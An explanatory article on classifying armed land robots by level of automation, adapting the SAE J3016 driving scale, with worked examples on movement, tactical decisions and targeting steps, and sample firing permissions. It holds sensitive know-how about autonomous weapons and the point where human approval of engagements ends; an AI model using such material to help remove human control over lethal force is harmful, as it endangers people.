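# Levels of automation for military land systems: adapting the SAE J3016 driving scale to land weapons

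## The driving scale and its adaptation to land weapons

Engineers often give a partly automatic machine a level, a number for how much of the work the machine does itself. The car industry's best-known scale is set out in J3016, a document issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the aerospace and vehicle industries. It defines six levels of driving automation for road vehicles, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the system does all of it under any conditions a human driver could manage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, a 2020 paper published on the Australian Army's website The Cove, Peter Milani rewrote the six levels for armed machines that fight on land.

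The adapted table, called the land scale here, keeps SAE's numbers and most of its level names. Because driving is only part of what an armed machine does, the table also has columns for targeting, the number of machines one person oversees, and how often that person has to step in. Anyone who rates a system on the land scale, or checks a rating, has to know both scales, because the same number on each can mean quite different divisions of work between person and machine.

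### How J3016 sorts driving features

The April 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* applies to systems that do part or all of the "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. This task is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. Its six parts are steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the road for objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes decisions about whether and when to travel, the destination and the waypoints. SAE calls these decisions strategic, following J. A. Michon's 1985 proposal to divide driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Changing lanes is tactical, and making a small steering correction is operational.

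Five questions then settle the level of a driving feature. Each "no" to the first four ends the search.

1. Does the feature control either the vehicle's sideways motion or its forward motion, continuously? If not, it is at level 0, No Driving Automation.
2. Does it control both at the same time? If not, level 1, Driver Assistance.
3. Does it also do all of the object and event detection and response, that is, notice the pedestrian, recognise her as one and brake? If not, level 2, Partial Driving Automation.
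4. Does it also perform the fallback, the response when something fails or when the vehicle is about to leave the conditions its makers designed for? If not, level 3, Conditional Driving Automation.
5. Do those conditions have limits? If they do, level 4, High Driving Automation. If they do not, level 5, Full Driving Automation.

The conditions in the last two questions make up the "operational design domain". It can include road types, weather, light, speed and geography. A level 5 system is designed without such limits, though it may still pull over and wait out a blizzard that would also stop a human driver.

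A single car can have features at several levels, so the level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car. SAE International gives the example of a car with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead (level 1), highway assistance (level 2), a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams (level 3) and automated valet parking (level 4). When all of these are off, the driver is at level 0. The exception is a vehicle built only for driverless operation, where the level can describe the whole vehicle. SAE International explains that automatic emergency braking does not count towards a level because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

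The human stops being the driver between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 feature steers and controls speed but cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver watches throughout and handles those events. A level 3 feature does the whole dynamic driving task, so the human may stop supervising but must stay ready to take over. When the system nears the limits of its operating conditions or detects a fault in itself, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. For instance, a traffic-jam feature that comes upon a crash scene hands control to its user, who steers around the wreck. At level 4 the human no longer has to stay ready, and a person on board is a passenger. SAE International marks this change by calling levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and levels 3 to 5 "automated driving".

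A vehicle's level of automation does not depend on where the human sits. Someone who steers over a radio link is a remote driver, and a vehicle with a remote driver and nobody aboard is still at level 0, 1 or 2. This matters when rating land weapons, because an uncrewed vehicle is easily mistaken for a highly automated one.

SAE International calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". They impose no requirements, and a feature that does not meet the definition of level 4 is not necessarily unsafe. The manufacturer assigns a level from its knowledge of the design rather than by measurement, since SAE holds that no complete set of tests could establish one. A feature designed for level 5 therefore stays at level 5 after it meets a road it cannot drive, and a prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 while a test driver sits ready to take the wheel. Similarly,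 a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still designated as the person who will take over.

SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, and the numbers do not rank features by merit. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track. A level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International concedes that the division of work and the conditions of use are two separate axes, which it combined into one set of levels for simplicity. Its full description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 therefore always gives both the level and the operational design domain.

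### Why Milani wanted a different classification

The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018) classed machines as automatic, autonomic or autonomous. Milani found these classes hard to specify clearly. He thought they were too prescriptive about how a machine comes to act by itself and did not adequately identify the tasks it takes over.

His example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It would rank low by method because it runs on standard reactive rules, but high by independence because it copes with a room where things move about and hardly ever needs a human. He writes that it "doesn't fit neatly" into the strategy's classes.

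This criticism seems right about the definitions but a little harsh on the strategy as a whole. In the strategy's main text, the Australian Army makes a similar point, warning that "autonomous platform" can mislead when only some of a platform's systems are autonomous. It advises readers to ask how much input a human gives, how much discretion the machine has and which aspect of the system is automated. Those are good questions, but three one-word classes cannot express the answers.

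J3016 offered a solution because SAE defines its levels by which tasks the human and the system each perform. A feature that follows hand-written rules and one that has learned from data can share a level if they leave the same work to the human. Milani wanted the same for weapons, a description of how tasks pass between human and machine that doesn't specify the mechanism or the standard of performance. The drawback of leaving out performance is that a machine that plans its own missions badly is at the same level as one that plans them well.

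Milani's paper came out the year before the 2021 edition. His bibliography lists the June 2018 edition and an SAE leaflet, apparently SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a two-page summary of the first edition. He seems to have drawn his wording more from the leaflet than from the standard. The leaflet uses "No Automation", "Partial Automation" and so on, where the 2021 edition inserts "Driving" into each name. Its last column reads "some driving modes" or "all driving modes", where his reads "some scenarios" or "all scenarios". SAE International has since dropped "driving mode" as imprecise because the term leaves out many of the conditions that make up an operational design domain. "Scenario" has much the same weakness, and Milani does not define it.

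### The land scale

Milani adds the term "autonomous weapon system" to the Army's vocabulary before discussing levels. He defines it as any uncrewed vehicle, on the ground, in the air or elsewhere, that carries a kinetic weapon and has "the ability to use it" without a human's direct approval for that particular engagement. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. The definition therefore excludes a crewed tank, however much its gun does unaided, and an uncrewed vehicle that carries only a jammer.

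Read literally, the word "ability" covers a machine that could fire without approval, even if its commander has chosen to approve every shot. J3016 instead assigns a level according to what is switched on. A robot with two firing modes could therefore change level in the middle of a patrol and remain an autonomous weapon system throughout.

The table itself also depends on three sizes of order. A tactical technique is a single action, such as going to a marked point; "GoTo" is the one example in the table. A tactical task is a job made up of such actions, for instance screening a road junction, which means watching it and reporting who comes. The mission is the overall purpose that the tasks serve. Here is the land scale in shortened wording:

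| Level and name | Behaviours | Decisions | Targeting | Failure recovery | Scenario | Supervisory oversight | Interaction frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No Automation | Human | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable | One crew position | Constant |
| 1 Control Systems Only | Machine runs control functions | Human | Human | Human | Some | One machine | Constant |
| 2 Partial Automation | Machine carries out techniques | Human orders each technique | Machine finds target, human approves, machine fires | Machine manages basic recovery; human is the fallback | Some | Fewer than five machines | Minutes |
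| 3 Conditional Automation | Machine carries out tasks | Human orders each task | Machine engages within preset parameters | Machine withstands more failures; human is the fallback | Some | A team of machines | Tens of minutes |
| 4 High Automation | Machine puts tasks in order to achieve the mission | Human gives the mission | Machine engages as the task requires | Machine recovers by itself | Some | Teams of teams | Hours |
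| 5 Full Automation | As level 4 | As level 4 | Machine engages as the mission requires | As level 4 | All | Teams of teams | Tens of hours |

Milani's original has one more column, with a sentence of narrative for each level. The level 1 sentence is useful because it names two quite different kinds of machine: those that can run with or without a crew aboard, and crewed ones with aids such as a tank's fire control system, which helps the crew aim the gun. In the level 2 sentence, the machine "takes over local navigation" and senses its surroundings, which no other column mentions.

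In the narrative for level 3, the machine carries out techniques that humans specify, but in the columns it carries out tasks. The columns make better sense, and a rater should follow them, because humans already specify techniques at level 2 and level 3 would otherwise be no step up. Levels 4 and 5 have identical narratives and differ in only three cells: what governs engagement, the range of scenarios, and the time between interactions, which is hours at level 4 and tens of hours at level 5.

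Under Milani's definition, an uncrewed, armed machine counts as an autonomous weapon system from level 3 in the targeting column. At level 2 a human approves before the machine fires, whereas at level 3 it fires if the situation meets parameters that someone fixed beforehand, and nobody approves the individual engagement. Milani's heading for the whole table is "AWS Levels of Automation", although the lower half of the scale describes machines that his definition excludes.

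### What carries over from J3016

The adaptation keeps five of the six level names from the SAE International leaflet. It renames only level 1, from "Driver Assistance" to "Control Systems Only", which is sensible because the machines may have no driver aboard to assist.

The failure recovery column corresponds to J3016's fallback. Both scales rely on a human for this up to level 3 and on the machine alone from level 4. Milani recognizes some machine recovery below level 4, with basic recovery at level 2 and more robustness at level 3. J3016 gives no credit for partial recovery, so a level 3 car that can park itself safely after most faults, but not all, is still at level 3. J3016 also specifies that a successful fallback by the machine ends in a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, while the land scale defines no such end state.

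The scenario column follows the same pattern as J3016's. Level 0 has no entry, levels 1 to 4 work in some conditions, and level 5 works in all of them. But the column doesn't specify which conditions "some" covers. For an armed robot, relevant conditions could include smoke, darkness, mud, jamming and the presence of civilians.

### What Milani replaced

J3016 has one column for motion control and one for detection and response. Milani replaced these with behaviours (the actions the machine carries out) and decisions (what the human still has to specify). This changes the subject of the scale from handling a vehicle to commanding it.

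In a car, the user picks the destination at every level, and SAE J3016 excludes that choice from the dynamic driving task. On the land scale, what the human chooses changes with the level: first a technique, then a task, then only the mission. Even the simplest of these choices, sending a robot to a point, means selecting a waypoint, which J3016 classes as strategic. J3016 uses "tactical" for driving decisions such as overtaking or choosing a speed, whereas soldiers use "tactical task" for a part of a battle. J3016 warns that the word may have other meanings in other fields.

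As a result, the same machine can have different level numbers on the two scales. For example, a small armed robot might drive to a point its operator has marked, steering round rocks and ditches, while the operator supervises three more like it and checks on each every few minutes. Its movement closely matches level 2 on the land scale. J3016 covers only public roads, so it applies to the robot only by analogy, but the analogy is clear. The robot would be at level 3 because it controls its own motion and does its own detection and response, since the operator cannot watch the ground ahead of all four machines, and the operator is there to take over when something goes wrong.

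The most important division on the driving scale, the point at which the human may stop watching, comes one level lower on the land scale. Up to level 1, a human interacts with the machine constantly. From level 2, minutes or longer pass between interactions. A reader who knows the driving scale will expect a level 2 land machine to need constant attention, and will misjudge both what it can do and what its operator is likely to notice.

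The 2018 edition of J3016 would also have been awkward for this robot because it allowed vehicles built purely for driverless operation only at levels 4 and 5. SAE International notes that the 2021 edition also allows them at level 3, if a remote user can take over when the system prompts them or a fault is evident. At levels 2 and 3 of the land scale, the machine is normally uncrewed and has a remote human as its fallback, so Milani had made this allowance a year before the car standard did.

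### What he added

Targeting has no parallel in a driving standard, and neither do the last two columns, supervisory oversight and interaction frequency. J3016 covers people who dispatch several driverless vehicles or help them remotely, but the number of vehicles per person does not affect the level.

These two columns also differ from the rest because they give quantities, "fewer than five machines" and "tens of minutes", which depend on the ground, the quality of the operator's screen, how often the machine gets stuck and how busy the enemy is. The columns for behaviours, decisions, targeting and recovery set out who does what, which one can read from a design. Milani says that his classification sets no performance standards, but also that it quantifies how often humans get involved. These statements are in some tension, since a machine that needs help every five minutes on a calm day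 and every thirty seconds under fire arguably has the same design in both cases. However, these are the only columns that a tester with a stopwatch could check, and J3016 has nothing comparable.

The extra columns also allow one machine to have different levels for different functions. J3016's five questions are nested, so a feature that performs the fallback also does the detection, and one that does the detection also controls the motion. Each feature therefore has one level and, as SAE International insists, cannot logically have two. The land scale's columns are not nested. A machine may plan its own route through a whole mission and still wait for a human before every shot, which puts it at level 4 for decisions and level 2 for targeting. Milani wrote that a single system is likely to combine aspects of several levels, but he gave no rule for turning such a mixture into one number. It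 is safer to use a level profile, which gives each function its own level.

### The table's standing in Australian defence documents

Milani wrote the paper as a submission to a concept that the Australian Defence Force was then preparing. *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), finished in November 2020, cites the paper. Squadron Leader Robert Vine, the concept's lead author, did not use the six levels as his categories.

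He sorts systems on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is technical and runs from remotely operated through pre-programmed and task-based reasoning to goal-based reasoning. The horizontal axis records human control in four grades:

- full human control
- human in the loop, where the machine cannot complete its task without a person
- human on the loop, where a person may interrupt
- human starts the loop, where a person sets the limits, starts the machine and lets it run

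This gives four categories. A remote control system can do little without its operator. An automatic system responds according to fixed rules, while an autonomic system carries out tasks that humans have set and responds by weighing probabilities. An autonomous system determines its own way to reach a goal. Vine doubts that a full example of an autonomous system exists yet and suggests that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, may come closest.

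Milani's objection applies to these definitions too, because the line between automatic and autonomic still depends on how the machine arrives at its response. One of the charts even includes a Roomba among its examples, though Vine cautions that the placements are only his opinion. But the separate axis for human control answers part of the objection. The concept also distinguishes reasoning about tasks from reasoning about goals, much as the land scale distinguishes carrying out tasks from achieving a mission. And Vine rates an imaginary aircraft function by function, which is in effect a level profile: a human supervises its take-off and landing, it flies the mission by itself, it waits for human confirmation before it fires, and it does not fire at all if the radio link fails. It is unclear whether either idea drew on the submission.

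The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) states that it adopts the Defence Force concept's spectrum, which it prints as a table with rows for remotely operated, automatic, autonomic and autonomous systems. The table merges the concept's two axes into one by giving each row a fixed human role, so an automatic system always has a human in the loop and an autonomic one always has a human on the loop. No row fits the air defence weapons Vine had described, which are automatic but engage on their own unless an operator overrides them. A diagram on the strategy's web page, *Robotic & Autonomous Systems (RAS) Strategy*, uses the labels remote controlled, optionally crewed and trusted autonomy instead.

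The Australian Army's 2022 strategy also differs from J3016 by assigning a level of autonomy to the whole system rather than to the feature in use. Under the strategy, a platform is fully autonomous only when every subsystem is autonomous and an autonomous supervisor controls them all. A car that parks itself does not qualify, because a person still decides when it should park.

The land scale has therefore remained one author's proposal, and its levels do not correspond to the official terms. The clearest example is "autonomic". Vine defines an autonomic system as one that may need human input to complete its function or may run without further supervision, so the term covers weapons on both sides of the boundary between levels 2 and 3 in targeting, above which a human no longer approves each engagement. Other armed forces may have adapted J3016 differently, so a "level 3" in a tender or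 test report is ambiguous unless its author names the scale used.

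## Rating movement and tactical decisions

The behaviours and decisions columns of the land scale describe the same handover from human to machine, one from each side, and their entries correspond exactly from level 2 upwards. For example, the machine carries out techniques when the human orders them, and works out the tasks when the human gives only the mission. A rater therefore needs only one number for both columns.

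When the columns seem to give different numbers, the rater has probably credited the machine with something its operator doesn't let it do. A robot that could plan its own screen, but whose operator marks every position by hand, is working at level 2. Milani gives no rule for this case. Rating the mode in use, as J3016 does, seems best, provided the rater records the mode.

The pairing does not hold at the bottom of the scale. The decisions entry is "Human" at both level 0 and level 1, so only the behaviours column distinguishes them.

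### Techniques, tasks and missions

Besides "GoTo", Milani mentions other behaviours in his main text: following a path, avoiding obstacles, scanning for targets, hiding, and cooperating with other robots. He describes a hierarchy in which complex, task-based behaviours drive simple movements, but he doesn't sort the behaviours into techniques and tasks. Scanning and hiding look like techniques. Avoiding obstacles is probably smaller than a technique, since any useful "GoTo" already includes it. He also discusses the tasks of screening, guarding, and delaying an enemy while human scouts withdraw.

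The three sizes of order differ in how much each leaves open. "Go to the bridge" is a technique, even if the bridge is 15 km away across a swamp. An order to screen a junction only 50 metres away is a task, because someone has to choose where to stand, which way to look, what to report and when to move. A mission states a purpose and leaves open whether to screen the junction at all.

Distance and difficulty therefore don't raise the level. A machine that crosses very rough ground at speed to a point on a map is still at level 2, even though it may be a great feat of engineering.

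### A screen at a track junction

Suppose that two small armed robots are waiting with their operator at the edge of a wood. Behind them a company of soldiers is resting at a farm and wants warning of anyone who approaches from the north. Two tracks meet 800 metres ahead, and the robots are to screen that junction until 18:00. A ditch with one usable crossing lies 300 metres out. At 2 metres per second the drive takes a little under seven minutes if nothing stops them. (The robots' guns matter only to the targeting column.)

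| Level | What the operator has to order | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No orders as such: someone steers, brakes and points the camera on each robot throughout | Nothing |
| 1 | "Hold two metres per second on this heading," then a correction at every rock and bend | How much power and steering will hold that speed and heading |
| 2 | To each robot: "Go to the ditch crossing." "Go to the hedge south of the junction." "Face north." "Scan and report movement." | The path between points, including the way round obstacles |
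| 3 | To both: "Screen the junction from the south until 18:00. Report people and vehicles." | The route, the crossing, the two positions, which robot watches which track |
| 4 and 5 | To both: "Warn the company at the farm of anyone coming from the north until 18:00." | Which tasks will do that, in what order, and when to change them |

Below level 3, the operator has to break the task into separate orders. At level 2, the operator gives eight orders to set up the screen, four per robot, and more to bring the robots home. At level 3, the operator gives one order, "screen the junction", and another when the robots should do something else. Above level 3, the machine has to work out for itself what the task is.

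The levels differ most when the situation changes. Suppose that at 15:00 vehicles begin to leave the track well north of the junction and cut across the fields towards the farm. The level 2 robots report whatever passes in front of their cameras, and the operator has to notice the pattern and mark new points. The level 3 robots may move to keep the junction in view, but they keep screening it until the operator orders a new task, even though these vehicles bypass it. At level 4, at least one robot should move to cover the fields without a new order, because the mission was to warn the farm. Milani's narrative for level 4 includes this ability to respond to changes in the situation.

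### Finding the boundary

A rater can place most machines by starting at the lowest level and asking who does the task that the next level up assigns to the machine. The rater moves up one level at a time until the answer is "a human", then gives the machine the level reached so far.

- Between 0 and 1: who holds the speed and heading between one touch of the controls and the next?
- Between 1 and 2: who gets the machine round the next rock?
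- Between 2 and 3: who picks the next waypoint?
- Between 3 and 4: who picks the next task, and who notices that the plan no longer fits?

The waypoint question covers only places chosen for a tactical reason, such as a hedge from which a robot can see two tracks. It does not cover the points that path-planning software constantly generates, which only describe how to reach a place. If a human chose every waypoint on a list loaded before departure, the robot is at level 2, even though it may drive for an hour without hearing from anyone and appear to be at level 3.

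Prepared instructions cause a similar problem one level up. If the operator adds "withdraw to the wood if anyone comes within 150 metres", the robots will change task by themselves, but this is still level 3 because the operator has already picked the new task. However, Milani wanted levels to be independent of method, so a machine that picks its tasks by general built-in rules could reach level 4, just as one that learned to pick them could. A workable test is whether the person commanding this mission chose the response in advance. This is harder to judge when the standing instructions cover many situations, so it helps to try the machine on a change that its orders don't mention.

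Noticing that the plan no longer fits is the harder half of the last question. A level 2 robot may well detect that it can't find a path to its next point, and a level 3 robot may detect that a parked lorry blocks its view of the junction, but neither detects that the junction no longer matters. Milani warns that an algorithm's output can be completely inappropriate in a situation its designers didn't anticipate, so a machine may be least likely to raise an alarm when the plan has failed. A demonstration in which everything goes as planned can't show that a machine is at level 4.

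### Where the two columns leave room for dispute

The scale has no row for teleoperation, in which a human controls a machine from a distance through a data link. The level 0 narrative mentions a human crew, which suggests people on board, and the level 1 narrative mentions optionally crewed machines. A rater might therefore be tempted to put every remote-controlled robot at level 1.

SAE's *J3016* (2021) treats a remote driver as a driver, and it avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently. In one of its examples, a car parks itself while its owner stands outside holding a button on the key fob, ready to let go if a dog runs into the car's path. The owner is a remote driver and the feature is at level 2, as it would be if she were watching from inside. By the same reasoning, a remotely driven robot is at level 0 on the land scale if its operator does all the steering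 over a radio link, and at level 1 if the robot holds its own speed or heading.

Occasional help is harder to rate. Suppose a level 3 robot stops at the ditch because it can't find the crossing. The operator can steer it across, or mark the crossing on a map and let it drive. In a news item about the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE (2021) placed a driverless car at level 3 if it depends on a remote driver in such a situation, and at level 4 if it needs only instructions. J3016 calls these instructions "remote assistance", which can include new goals or tasks and doesn't lower the level.

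On the land scale, marking the crossing amounts to ordering a technique, which defines level 2. One click in an afternoon shouldn't lower the robot's rating, but if the operator has to mark the way on most trips, the robot isn't really choosing its own waypoints. As a rough guide, Milani's interaction frequency column puts interactions minutes apart at level 2 and tens of minutes apart at level 3, so a robot that needs a click every few minutes fits level 2 better. A rater should report the number of such clicks along with the level.

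The columns also don't specify who divides the work within a team of robots. If an operator tells one robot to screen the northern track and another to screen the eastern one, each has its own task and is at level 3. If the operator gives the pair a single task, the robots have to divide it between themselves. This requires more automation, but the rating is still level 3.

Level 4 is the level most likely to mislead, because it means much more on the land scale than on the driving scale. J3016 leaves strategic choices out of the dynamic driving task. SAE acknowledges that software running a fleet of driverless taxis may choose the timing, the routes and even the destinations, but those choices remain outside the task and can't raise the level. The new edition SAE International published in September 2026 rewords the short descriptions of the levels but still applies them only to the dynamic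 driving task.

Suppose a driverless shuttle does all the driving within a military base and brings itself to a safe stop when something fails. It is at driving level 4. But someone still gives it each destination, which is a "GoTo", so by analogy it would be at level 2 in the land scale's first two columns. If a manufacturer puts a gun on such a vehicle and advertises a "level 4" weapon system, the claim may be true of the driving, but a buyer who knows only the land scale will expect a machine that plans its own missions.

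Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries in both columns, so evidence about movement or tactical decisions cannot separate them. The safest rating here for any machine that sequences its own tasks is 4. Whether it qualifies for level 5 depends on the scenario and targeting columns.

### How far machines drive by themselves

Of the tasks handed over to machines, driving to a given point off road has the most public evidence, and machines have become fairly good at it. The biggest trials are those of RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme begun in 2021 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its first experiment, according to Army Technology's *DARPA's uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test*, vehicles made more than 40 desert runs of 3.2 km each at up to 32 km/h. For the second phase, DARPA (2023) wanted longer courses, fewer human interventions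 and twice the speed required in the first.

The second phase opened in Texas in late 2023. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 30 successful runs on courses of 5 to 16 km, over 240 km in total, at up to 48 km/h and with nobody on board. Neither team had worked in the area, seen sensor data from it, or practiced before the official courses. The result is therefore good evidence of local navigation, the ability that separates level 2 from level 1.

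In the same experiment, a 12-ton tracked vehicle covered another 48 km in what DARPA calls an autonomous route-following mode, intended to test low-level control. If people laid out the route, as seems likely from the mode's name, the vehicle was following a preloaded list, and the run could support a rating of level 2 at most.

DARPA did not report the number of interventions or the distance between them, although one of its goals was to lower the intervention rate. The kilometres driven show that the vehicles can cover the ground, but not how much human attention they need.

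Smaller research trials do report interventions, over much shorter distances. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent a wheeled robot around a mixed-terrain route five times, about 6.4 km in all. The robot first plans its path from the shape of the ground measured by its laser scanner, a method that tends to treat tall grass like a wall. When it finds no way through, it sends laser images to OpenAI's AI model GPT-5, which estimates how much power the robot would use crossing the blocked patch and how much shaking and wheel slip this would cause. The robot then plans again, and a human intervenes only if that also fails.

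Planning from shape alone, the robot drove 59.6% of the way by itself and averaged 69 metres between interventions. With GPT-5's estimates, it drove 97.0% of the way by itself and averaged 413 metres. Jiao and colleagues also report that interventions fell from 11 to 3. These counts fit the other figures only if they refer to one lap of about 1.3 km rather than all five laps.

If the two robots at the junction did equally well on their own ground, each would need about two interventions in its 800 metres. If they planned from shape alone, each would need about seven, and the operator would drive about 320 metres of the route. That is hardly level 2 in practice, although the machine is designed for level 2. The better result also depends on a connection to OpenAI's servers, which an armed robot could easily lose.

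Other trials from 2026 point to similar limits:

- A ground robot on a 563-metre rural route needed ten manual interventions in the runs where it relied on its own sensors, as *When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports. If all ten fell within the three runs that the paper maps, that is one every 170 metres or so. The proposed remedy is for the robot to request an aerial view from a drone when it is unsure of the way. Such help wouldn't lower its level on the land scale, because no human gives an extra order.
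- In five off-road runs in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), the total number of interventions ranged from 16 to 2, depending on how the vehicle chose its direction. The best method also finished soonest, in 326 seconds, or nearly three minutes per intervention. One of the weaker methods was overconfident and drove the vehicle into dead ends.
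- *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* describes a full-size military-type buggy that drove itself at 5 metres per second, with a safety driver aboard. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) also states that the buggy had the terrain and obstacles in memory beforehand and used no sensor except satellite and inertial positioning. The trial is therefore evidence of vehicle control, but not of the sensing that Milani includes in level 2.

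Speed makes local navigation harder because the vehicle has less time to sense what is ahead. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reported a half-second delay between sensing and a finished map in the off-road software of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which also supplied one of the RACER teams. At 48 km/h, a vehicle covers almost 7 metres in that time. The one-fifth-scale truck in *AlphaTruck* (2026) carries all its computing on board because radio and satellite positioning are often unreliable off road. It drives at 6 to 10 metres per second. At higher speeds, its sensor data smear and it can't sense far enough ahead to react.

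All these are level 2 problems. In the research trials, the machine has to find a route to a given destination. Even if it did this perfectly, someone would still have to decide where it should go and why.

### How far they make tactical choices

Much less public information is available on tactical decisions. DARPA's RACER teams began writing software for "global planning with tactics" only in the late 2023 experiment, when they also held focus groups with soldiers on what tactical reasoning should take into account. DARPA's closing account of the programme, *RACER's Finish Line* (2026), does not report how that work turned out.

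That account does describe two events with US Army units. In October 2025, engineers used the heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-projected explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise at the National Training Center in California "tasked" the lighter vehicles with long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says that RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in tests that autumn, but again gives no intervention rates. Its programme manager spoke of robots replacing scouts who go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory, but that figure describes an intended use and was not measured in the exercise.

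The reconnaissance may have been a level 3 task, but DARPA doesn't say who chose the observation points or who decided when the vehicles had seen enough. The word "task" doesn't settle the level, because soldiers use it both for telling a vehicle to find out what is in a valley and for sending it to six marked points with a camera running. Without those details, a careful rater would enter level 2 and note that level 3 is possible. The minefield demonstration is similarly unclear, since a human may have ordered each step of the breach.

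Ukraine uses many ground robots, but they do little without an operator. Uncrewed machines there, including ground robots, carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, today's drones and ground robots still depend on a continuous link to a human, who navigates, identifies targets and fires. Most become useless if jamming or terrain cuts the link. Navigation assistance and automatic target recognition are routine in Ukraine, though CSIS doesn't say how many ground robots have them.

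On that description, a typical Ukrainian ground robot is at level 0 or 1 for movement and decisions. A robot with a navigation aid that can take it to a marked point without steering from the operator reaches level 2. In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that they think future systems will need to plan their own route, find the target and choose how to strike it after a human gives them a goal. That is level 4 in both columns, and they write that nobody has yet fielded a system that does all of this. The closest example they name is the V2U, a Russian aerial drone.

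## Rating targeting

Movement and tactical decisions share one rating on the land scale, but targeting needs its own.

The targeting column has six short entries, and a rater has to break an engagement into steps to apply them. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends in an attack. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, and other writers divide the sequence in slightly different ways, but seven steps are enough here:

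- Detect: notice that something is there.
- Classify: sort it into a broad kind, such as person, truck or sheep.
- Identify: establish exactly what it is and whose side it is on.
- Select: pick it as the thing to attack.
- Approve: decide that this attack may go ahead.
- Fire: aim and release the weapon, and steer it if it homes.
- Assess: check what the shot did and whether to fire again.

| Step | Levels 0 and 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
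|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, classify | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Human | Machine proposes, human checks | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Human | Machine proposes | Machine, within preset parameters | Machine, as the task requires | Machine, as the mission requires |
| Approve | Human | Human, every engagement | Nobody at the time; a human set the parameters | Nobody | Nobody |
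| Fire | Human, perhaps with aiming aids at level 1 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Human | Human, before approving another shot | Machine | Machine | Machine |

This table is partly interpretation. Milani writes that at level 2 the system "acquires", which seems to cover every step up to a proposed target. He doesn't mention assessment, but any machine that may fire twice without approval has to do some assessment itself.

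### Where approval ends

Between levels 2 and 3, the human stops approving individual engagements, and Milani's definition of an autonomous weapon system begins to apply.

Whether the target is chosen before or after activation is a good test of whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. Work explains that the user of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target before activating the weapon, while an autonomous weapon chooses the target itself after the user activates it.

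One approval can cover several targets. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition finds its own vehicle. The US military counts this as semi-autonomous because a human picked the group, and by analogy it is at level 2. LOCAAS, an experimental American missile, was to search 160 square kilometres or more for missile launchers that matched a stored library. The operator would not have known which launchers, if any, it would find, so it belongs at level 3. If the person approving could point to the targets, the rating is 2. Approving "anything in that valley for the next hour" only sets parameters, so the rating is 3 even if the procedure calls it target approval.

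Automation after approval doesn't raise a weapon's level. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the VGI-9, a widely used guidance kit for small attack drones. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The drone then flies the final approach by itself, even if jamming cuts the link. On a strict reading, the drone doesn't reach level 2, because the pilot, rather than the machine, acquired the target. Another Ukrainian kit, ZIR, detects targets itself from about a kilometre away. It is at level 2 if the operator confirms each target, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces leave engagement decisions to humans.

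A rating of 2 means that a human approved the shot, even if that human lacked the information to judge it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no picture of the target and relies on a computer for its height, speed and identification signals. A robot operator who sees only a red box labelled "enemy truck" is in much the same position.

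### Sample permissions for the junction

In the earlier example, two small armed robots screen a track junction until 18:00 while a company of soldiers rests at a farm behind them. At levels 0 and 1 the robots need no permission to fire, because the operator fires and follows the orders that apply to any soldier. From level 2 up, the permission must cover what the machine may do. The limits below are invented, but they show how the levels differ.

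| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Propose targets within 300 metres of the junction | Within 300 metres of the junction | Wherever the current task applies | Wherever the mission applies |
| Time window | Each approval lapses after 15 seconds | 14:00 to 18:00 | Until the task ends | Until the mission ends |
| Target type | Whatever the operator approves | Light trucks with a mounted machine gun | Whatever the task requires | Whatever the mission requires |
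| Number of engagements | One per approval | Two for the pair, then hold fire and report | As many as the task requires | As many as the mission requires |

Even at level 2, someone has to decide how long an approval lasts. If a truck approved as a target passes behind a barn and the approval has no time limit, the robot may fire at a different truck that comes out on the other side.

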